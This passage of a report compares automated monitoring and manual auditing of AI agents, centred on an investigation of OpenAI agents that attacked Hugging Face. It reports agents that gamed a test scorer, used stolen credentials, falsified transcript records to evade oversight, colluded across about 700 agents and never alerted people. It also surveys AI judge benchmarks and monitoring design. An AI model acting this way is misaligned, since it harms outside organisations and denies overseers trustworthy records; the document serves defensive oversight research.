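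Even among the better transcripts, many had lost some activity when an agent's computing environment restarted, and none showed the times of individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent had happened to check a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

### Using a model to read the record

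Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all. Three people with six days on site could read only a tiny part of them.

Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the transcript reading. In each of 12 searches, Sol went through all the transcripts looking for a particular behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance. Other Sol agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote up the results.

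The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. Sol chose most of these parts, but the investigators also read some at random and some that OpenAI's researchers suggested. The Sol agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read all of it closely. They say the results of the searches for large joint projects and for team structures went mostly unread.

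This was still a manual audit, but the investigators received much of the evidence through a model, and they found that the model made mistakes. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious.

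Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The earlier objection to similar models judging each other applies here too. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model, such as Claude. Comparing its results with Sol's would have shown which passages most needed human review.

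The agents had also altered some of the evidence. They had found ways to make a transcript show a false result or record a different command from the one they ran. An early search for deception missed all of these changes. A later search found them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and the investigators know it missed others. The examples they found were all small, easily recognised tests, but more skilful changes would be harder to find.

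OpenAI's account seems to conflict with this. The company says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may mean that the logs correctly recorded whatever the tools returned, but those logs would still mislead a reader if the agent had made a tool return something false.

### Coordination among 1,200 agents

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. That number is an estimate from one of Sol's searches, and some of those agents may have taken part only briefly.

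A monitor that checked one session at a time could have flagged many of these agents. In preliminary tests after the breach, OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer it offers with its coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. But 700 separate flags would not show that the agents were working together, or who was directing them.

The investigators matched messages with the agents that had written and read them. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], took over research notes from an earlier agent with the same task and began assigning work to others. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. The agents it directed often passed work on, so the investigators followed these chains in 30 randomly chosen transcripts. In nine of them, the agent had at some point received work that led back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample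 of 30, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% would be a lot of influence for one agent.

Reviewers can understand some sessions only by reading them alongside others. Agents recruited other agents that were running out of time, or that believed they could no longer pass, to volunteer for experiments likely to ruin the volunteer's own task. The results went to the rest of the group. A reviewer who read only the volunteer's session might mistake the experiment for an ordinary crash or a strange mistake.

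The wider search also let the investigators check whether any agents had raised an alarm. Many agents had written that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from part of it. Yet Sol found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person what the others were doing, and none of those agents tried to. Because a flag usually reports something an agent did, finding that almost no agents raised an alarm requires searching every session, and the finding's reliability depends on how well the search detects such cases.

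### The apparent motive

The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. "Motive" here means the purpose an agent gave in its written reasoning, which may not fully explain its behaviour.

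The best evidence for the second explanation is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, which they had worked out within hours of setting up the message board. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so another copy of the answer would have been of little use to them.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check. They could have passed by submitting the answers they had. According to one commenter on LessWrong, the test's public code does include the check, which would make the agents' mistake reasonable.

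Wijk and colleagues also had Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could give each agent several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the scorer | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computing resources or logins | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
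| Following an assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures do little to distinguish between the two explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the top motives. The conclusion depends more on a second step, in which Sol chose one main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

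That lead is uncertain. If Sol had wrongly put just 15 agents in the larger group, the two motives would be level at 45 each. Such mistakes are plausible, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. The investigators acknowledge this ambiguity and say they did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The 100 agents were also not a random sample of the 700. They joined after others had found a way in, when most agents on the board were turning to the attack, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it. Some had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

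The evidence favours the scorer explanation, mainly because the agents already had the answers, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation for some of them. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent trying to manipulate the scorer. Fixing impossible tasks might help in both cases.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some unsolved tasks may be possible, but the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

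### Searching older logs

After the breach, OpenAI used its models to search the reasoning, actions and results in millions of sessions from earlier training and tests. This kind of search can find behaviour that nobody knew to look for when the sessions ran.

It showed that the problem had grown during training. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents became more likely to probe systems they were not supposed to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded such behaviour without realising it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score.

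A reviewer looking at one session could have caught the copying, but not the trend. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the breach to make its searches catch more behaviour of the same type. The searches are therefore probably better at finding repeats of the July incident than at finding new kinds of behaviour.

The review of older logs also revealed access to outside organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI learned that an agent had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. The access alone doesn't show whether the agent was working for a customer, working for OpenAI's staff or taking a test, so it shouldn't be counted as a failure of a public product. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations in all, but a notification doesn't prove that a break-in succeeded.

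The search for unknown incidents reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day. The outside investigators used about $67,000 worth of OpenAI's models per day on site, not counting their own time, but their job was much narrower. They had a known incident to investigate, a period of about a week to cover, and the name of a message board to search for.

### How independent the investigation was

Several LessWrong readers thought OpenAI had restricted the outside team too much, and objected to the short period, the fixed list of questions and OpenAI's power to remove material. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to take part in future investigations. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data.

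Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about goodwill. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. The report includes findings awkward for OpenAI, such as the false results in its transcripts and a motive that differs from the company's account. The greater weakness is probably what the team never got to examine, especially the decision to let testing continue after the June alert.

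METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and deployment conditions produced the agents' motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR would prefer that independent researchers do this work or at least review it. One LessWrong commenter wants the law to require companies to admit investigators after a sufficiently serious incident, with the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

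## Automated monitoring and manual auditing compared

In all seven cases, software read most of the material and people checked part of the results. The cases differ in who did the monitoring, how often they did it, and how much people read.

| Case | Observer | Data collected | Frequency | First judge | Human role | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa skills | University researchers | Listings and test conversations | Mostly one-off studies | Rules and keyword detectors | Label examples, check some flags | Code that changes after the test |
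| GPT Store | Outside researchers | Listings, links and a few thousand conversations | Every two weeks | GPT-4o mini | Read every flagged listing | Harmful instructions behind a harmless listing |
| ClawHub | The registry and outside researchers | Skill files | At upload, then daily | Scanners and an AI judge | Label small samples, investigate campaigns | Instructions that a skill downloads later |
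| Hosted models | Outside testers | Replies to fixed prompts | Hourly to every few months | Statistical tests | Decide whether a change matters | Requests outside the fixed set |
| Clio | Anthropic | Samples of user conversations | Repeated runs | Claude | Read cluster descriptions, open suspicious clusters | Rare cases and attacks split between accounts |
| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | Trajectories, activations and network logs | Continuous | Probes and AI judges | Respond to alerts | Violations that an early layer clears |
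| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI and outside investigators | Transcripts and message-board entries | Once, after the event | GPT-5.6 Sol | Choose the questions, read selected passages | Records that OpenAI did not supply |

Anthropic and OpenAI had the most data on what the assistants did, but they were the least independent observers because they were judging their own products. Outside testers could publish whatever they found but saw only a small part of what the assistants did. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had some independence and some of the broader access to data.

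People also tended to review only what software had selected, so they usually never saw a violation that the software missed. Some teams sampled what their software had cleared, but GPTracker's researchers read only 120 such listings, and OpenAI sends its random 5% sample to another AI judge. None of the seven cases has a recall figure for everything it monitored.

Much therefore depends on the judges' accuracy. ClawHub's scanners rarely flagged the same skills, but researchers can't tell from that disagreement which scanners were wrong. To measure a judge's errors, researchers need records whose correct labels they already know.

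### How often AI judges are wrong

In January 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, published a test made for this purpose. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who tested ClawHub's detectors.) It has 1,505 pairs of records. Both records in a pair answer the same request, but only one of them misbehaves. The researchers showed the 3,010 records to 22 language models, which had to say whether each contained misbehaviour. There were three kinds:

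- safety and permission violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request (1,172 records)
- sycophancy and bias, where a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one (962 records)
- specification gaming, where a model appears to succeed by exploiting a loophole in the task or its scoring (876 records)

The first kind is closest to what people in this field usually mean by security behaviour, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were attempting the third.

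The researchers report two error rates. The miss rate is the share of misbehaving records that the judge clears, so it equals 1 minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that the judge flags. (This differs from the share of flags that are wrong, which also depends on the base rate.) They tried two prompts, one that asked only for a verdict and one that also required the judge to quote its evidence. These are the overall results for four of the models:

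| Judge | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

When the four judges had to quote evidence, all of them missed less, but three also raised more false alarms, perhaps because the requirement led them to quote something even when nothing was wrong. Anthropic noticed a similar tendency when it asked Claude to name problems in conversations.

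Across all 22 judge models, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), though a few, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did fairly well on both. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. The kind of misbehaviour also matters. DeepSeek-V3 missed only 1% of safety and permission violations but flagged 47% of the harmless records paired with them.

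A live monitor would probably do better than this on ordinary traffic, because the harmless records here were near-copies of violations, unlike most everyday sessions. The researchers also chose mainly cheap models, several of them now old. Some of the counted errors may have been correct judgements. In the question-answering records, the reply labelled harmless was the one people had preferred in an older dataset, and it may only have been the less harmful of two harmful replies.

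### How often people disagree

Later tests compared newer judges with human reviewers, and some also compared the reviewers with each other. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had pairs of people label agent trajectories as safe or unsafe. *LPS-Bench* (2026) did the same for agents that operate a computer, with a third label for runs that failed. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) had five security experts mark the individual actions that exceeded what a client had allowed.

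| Test | Reviewers per record | Records on which all reviewers agreed | Judge's matches on those records |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 2 | 128 of 160 (80%) | 109 of 128 (85%) |
| *LPS-Bench* | 2 | 210 of 216 (97%) | 202 of 210 (96%) |
| *ScopeBench* | 5 | 68 of 100 (68%) | 67 of 68 (99%) |

Five people are less likely than two to agree unanimously, so the 68% doesn't mean that the security experts were less consistent. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had a similar result with three reviewers, who were unanimous on 165 of 243 items (68%) and each chose a different label on 11.

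Agreement in *LPS-Bench* was probably high partly because reviewers had safety criteria written for each case. A company can't write criteria for each of its users' sessions, and without them, disagreement between reviewers limits what any judge can achieve. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the GPT-5.4 judge matched a given reviewer's label 78% of the time, and the other reviewer matched it 80% of the time. Replacing the judge with a second person would therefore have improved agreement very little.

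*ScopeBench* supports the same point. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, raised nine false alarms on the 100 runs the experts reviewed, measured against their majority view. In eight of the nine, one or two of the experts had also seen a violation. The false alarms seem to have come more from strict readings of an unclear rule than from mistakes about the facts.

Published agreement figures may still overstate how reliable the judges are, because researchers tend to remove doubtful cases that a live monitor would have to judge. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples, some because the scenario was ambiguous and others because more than one label was defensible.

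As with ClawHub's scanners, raw agreement is misleading when violations are rare. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), one AI judge agreed with a human reviewer on 77 of 100 records. The reviewer had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14.

In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual checks on 269 of 300 safety verdicts. In 28 of the 31 cases where its safety verdict was wrong, it also misjudged how helpful the model it was judging had been. It had probably misread those interactions altogether, so a clearer safety rule probably wouldn't have helped much.

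Safety may be harder for AI judges to assess than other qualities. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that their safety scores were among the furthest from human judgement. It recommends using AI judges for a first pass and having people review safety-sensitive work. Attackers can also write text to mislead an AI judge, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) found this risk in several of the 45 studies it reviewed.

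### One violation in 100,000 sessions

The false-alarm problem that skill-vetter would face on ClawHub gets worse as violations become rarer. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a month, 100 of which contain a violation. Its screen catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second stage then examines the flagged sessions, keeping 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

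| | Violations | Harmless sessions | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second stage | 81 | 100 | 45% |

If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, the first stage alone would create about 1,700 hours of work a month, enough for roughly 11 full-time reviewers. The second stage reduces this to 181 flags, or 30 hours of work, but the provider misses nine more violations.

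The second stage can do this only if it doesn't repeat too many of the first stage's mistakes. If it kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, reviewers would have to review 1,000 false alarms along with the same 81 violations.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is lower than the rates in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, but it may be realistic. OpenAI's first internal monitor raised moderate alerts much less often than that, though nobody outside the company knows its recall.

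Random reading is much worse at finding violations. If a person reads 1,000 of the 10 million sessions, the chance of finding any of the 100 violations is about 1%. People would need to read nearly 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance. If they find none in 1,000 sessions, they can conclude only that the violation rate is probably below about 0.3%, or 30,000 violations a month.

There is a way to estimate how common violations are without finding them all, which Caldwell and colleagues used to correct for their judge's errors. If q is the share of records that the judge flags, Se its recall and Sp its specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate), then

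true rate = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In *ScopeBench* the judge read 1,213 runs and flagged 331, so q was 0.273. To estimate the other two quantities, an expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 cleared runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the flagged runs, 36 were violations, and the cleared ones contained none. After weighting, this gave a recall of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%, and the formula gives

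(0.273 + 0.905 − 1) / (1 + 0.905 − 1) ≈ 0.197

or about 240 violations instead of 331. (The 100% is itself uncertain. Finding none in 50 cleared runs is compatible with about 50 more violations in the rest, which would put recall at a little over 80%.)

The correction works there because violations were common. In the example of 10 million sessions, it gives the right answer of 100 if the provider knows its false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%. If the provider believes the rate is 0.09%, the formula gives about 1,200 violations. If it believes 0.11%, the result is below zero. A provider can't realistically label enough sessions to measure the rate that precisely, so it can't use the number of flags to work out the number of rare violations.

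### Delay and computing cost

The clearest advantage of automated monitoring is speed. OpenAI's alerts typically reach staff within minutes, while GPTracker could take two weeks to detect a new GPT, and the outside report on the Hugging Face breach appeared six weeks after the attack. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, mention an agent at Meta that exposed company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. A monthly audit would have helped explain that leak, but would have come too late to stop it.

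Even a delay of minutes is too long if the first harmful action can't be undone. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) therefore place the judge before the action. Simple rules look at what the agent is about to do and what it has done so far. One rule might respond to an upload that follows access to sensitive data. If a rule applies, the agent has to wait while an AI judge reads the recent record, and the system can block the action. The researchers replayed 149 recorded runs from a public benchmark, 81 of them unsafe, and compared this with sending every action to the judge:

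| | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms | Judge calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Judge selected actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Checking only selected actions cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs. The full check caught ten that the selective check missed. In five of these, the selection rules had skipped the important action, twice because the log recorded a browser click by number and didn't show which button the agent had pressed.

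The system also counted a detection whenever the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused to read a record with harmful content, which may have inflated the detection rate. Of the 59 detections, 14 depended entirely on these refusals. Without them, the rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the judge refused a record because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word. A refusal therefore isn't evidence that the judge understood what had happened, although treating it as an alarm is a sensible precaution.

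The 5.9% false-alarm rate comes from four of 68 safe runs. Applied to 10 million sessions, it would mean about 590,000 false alarms.

The cost of judging a session depends mainly on how much the judge reads. *ScopeBench*'s judge could search long agent records with tools and cost an average of $0.23 per attempt. At that rate, judging 10 million sessions would cost $2.3 million. At Clio's published cost, summarising 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900. People reading 10 million sessions at ten minutes each would need close to 1,000 working years. Manual audits are affordable only because they cover few sessions, and even AI-assisted ones can be expensive. OpenAI's reported cost for searching its old logs was $500,000 a day.

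Screening in stages can greatly reduce the computing power that monitoring requires. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations, at first added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what looked risky.

The remaining issue is the cost of keeping the records. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. They argue that storing every reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractical, and that several companies hold the data and don't share it. They suggest recording less about low-risk agents, such as one that summarises meetings. This is reasonable, but it saves money now at the expense of later audits, because investigators won't have the missing records.

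### What reviewers miss

The quality of a manual audit depends on the people who do it, and several studies from 2026 give reasons for caution. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected results, but often failed to run the one check that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence hardly changed from task to task, even though their success varied. A reviewer's confidence and the number of checks in a log are therefore weak evidence that a review worked.

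Better displays may not stop people from missing errors when they review an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's steps in order. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

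A high volume of alerts further weakens human review. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers come to trust the automated output, approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills they would need to disagree. This can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it.

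So sending more cases to people can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that safety was highest when an agent's guard referred only some actions to a tiring reviewer. A made-up example shows how this can happen. A guard that refers 500 actions a day passes on all ten of the dangerous ones, but a tired reviewer recognises only four. A guard that refers 50 passes on eight, and a fresh reviewer recognises seven. (The study also found only moderate agreement about which of 125 actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52.)

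The amount of review also depends on how well a system flags results that may be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second was better at flagging the results that needed checking. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, so these limits affect most agents in use.

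### New kinds of violation

The case for human auditors is stronger for behaviour that nobody has described yet. Yang and colleagues tested whether training could prepare an automated judge to detect such behaviour. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to zero. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%, and training on all the kinds of example they had collected still left it at 70%. A larger model showed the same pattern.

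Fixed rules detect an even narrower range of violations. In *ScopeBench*, each agent had to find a secret code that lay beyond the permitted boundary. Searching the records for that code would have found 46 of the 331 runs that the AI judge flagged. In the other 285, the judge had to work out from the context that a request went to a forbidden machine or account. An AI judge can therefore recognise violations that the rules do not list, as long as it knows where the boundary is.

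There is little direct evidence on whether people or programs find more new problems. The closest large comparison is of manual and automated attacks on models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break 30 protected AI systems on a training site. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

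The gap is not good evidence of the effect of automation, because participants chose their own method, and those who could write an attack program may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who tried six prompts and gave up counted as a manual failure. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

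People who succeeded by hand were often quicker than those who used automation, about five times quicker in some challenges. Mulla and colleagues conclude that people should devise the strategy and programs should carry it out. That is plausible for auditing too, but the people they studied were trying to cause a known kind of failure, whereas an auditor has to notice unfamiliar failures in someone else's records.

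Automated monitoring flags an action, but a manual audit can better explain why it happened, which a provider needs to know to prevent similar actions. In the Hugging Face investigation, software did much of the reading, but people chose the questions that led them to a different motive from the one OpenAI gave.

### A combined design

The strengths and weaknesses above suggest a division of labour. Software should screen everything, and people should review what it classifies with the least confidence, check what it has cleared, and investigate the cases that matter most. Most parts of this arrangement already exist in at least one of the seven cases.

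The first step is to block the failures the provider can foresee. An agent that summarises meetings doesn't need permission to make payments, and removing that permission is more reliable than watching for its misuse. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits are useful but point out that they work only for failures someone has predicted. If an action is sometimes necessary but can't be undone, the system can hold it while a judge checks it, as Zhang and colleagues do.

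A lightweight screen then covers all the remaining activity, and a second stage examines its flags using different evidence. The screen's threshold should depend on where the flags go, because it can raise many more false alarms if they go to another program than if they go straight to people.

People read every flag that survives. They also need random samples of what each stage dismissed. In the example of 10 million sessions, the three groups differ enormously in what a reviewer can expect to find:

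| Group | Sessions | Violations | Expected in 1,000 random sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by both stages | 181 | 81 | Read all of them |
| Dismissed by the second stage | about 9,900 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Cleared by the first stage | about 9.99 million | 10 | 0.001 |

An hour spent on the second group finds about 900 times as many violations as an hour spent on the third. The third group still needs some attention because it is the only place to find a kind of violation that the screen can't recognise at all. A stronger AI judge can read a larger share of this group than people can. Even a 5% sample would contain only half a violation on average, so the provider would have to combine results over many months.

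Planting violations is a quicker way to measure how many the monitors catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests putting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it notices. Simulated attacks, which OpenAI already uses, apply the same idea to the whole system. If a provider planted 100 violations and the monitors caught 90, their recall on violations of that type would probably be between about 83% and 94%. If only the software or only the reviewer misses a planted case, the provider also learns which of the two needs attention. The paper also proposes dividing long reviews into shifts, tracking whether people overrule the agent less often as they tire, and re-examining past decisions.

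Targeted audits look for problems that flags and random samples are likely to miss. Good reasons to start one include a change of model, a new permission, a group of similar flags from unrelated accounts, and a serious incident elsewhere. The auditors should choose their own questions and be able to request records that no monitor selected. At least some auditors should come from outside the company.

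The provider then adds each confirmed finding to the screen as a new rule or example, and has to test the updated screen on cases that weren't used to make the change. Zhang and colleagues had a language model revise their rules five times after studying its mistakes. The final version caught 95% of the unsafe runs it had learned from, but only 72.8% on new tasks. On a separate validation set, the revisions raised the false-alarm rate from 12% to 24%. A provider that looked only at the 95% figure would think its monitor caught nearly all unsafe runs. Training on one kind of violation can also make a judge worse at detecting another, so the test set should include old kinds as well as new ones.

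### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act sets the main legal duty to monitor AI systems after release. It applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess loan applicants. Providers must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The requirement on interactions could cover some extensions. The article doesn't specify whether software or people should do the analysis, and it sets no minimum recall.

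The Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months and to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner in the most serious cases. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee systems effectively and should be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

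A general assistant is not automatically high-risk, so Article 72 may not apply to much of the activity in the seven cases. The companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including to test their models adversarially and to track and report serious incidents.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A fault that is equally likely to begin at any time of year will have existed for six months on average by the next annual audit, so annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company's monitoring works than to catching faults.
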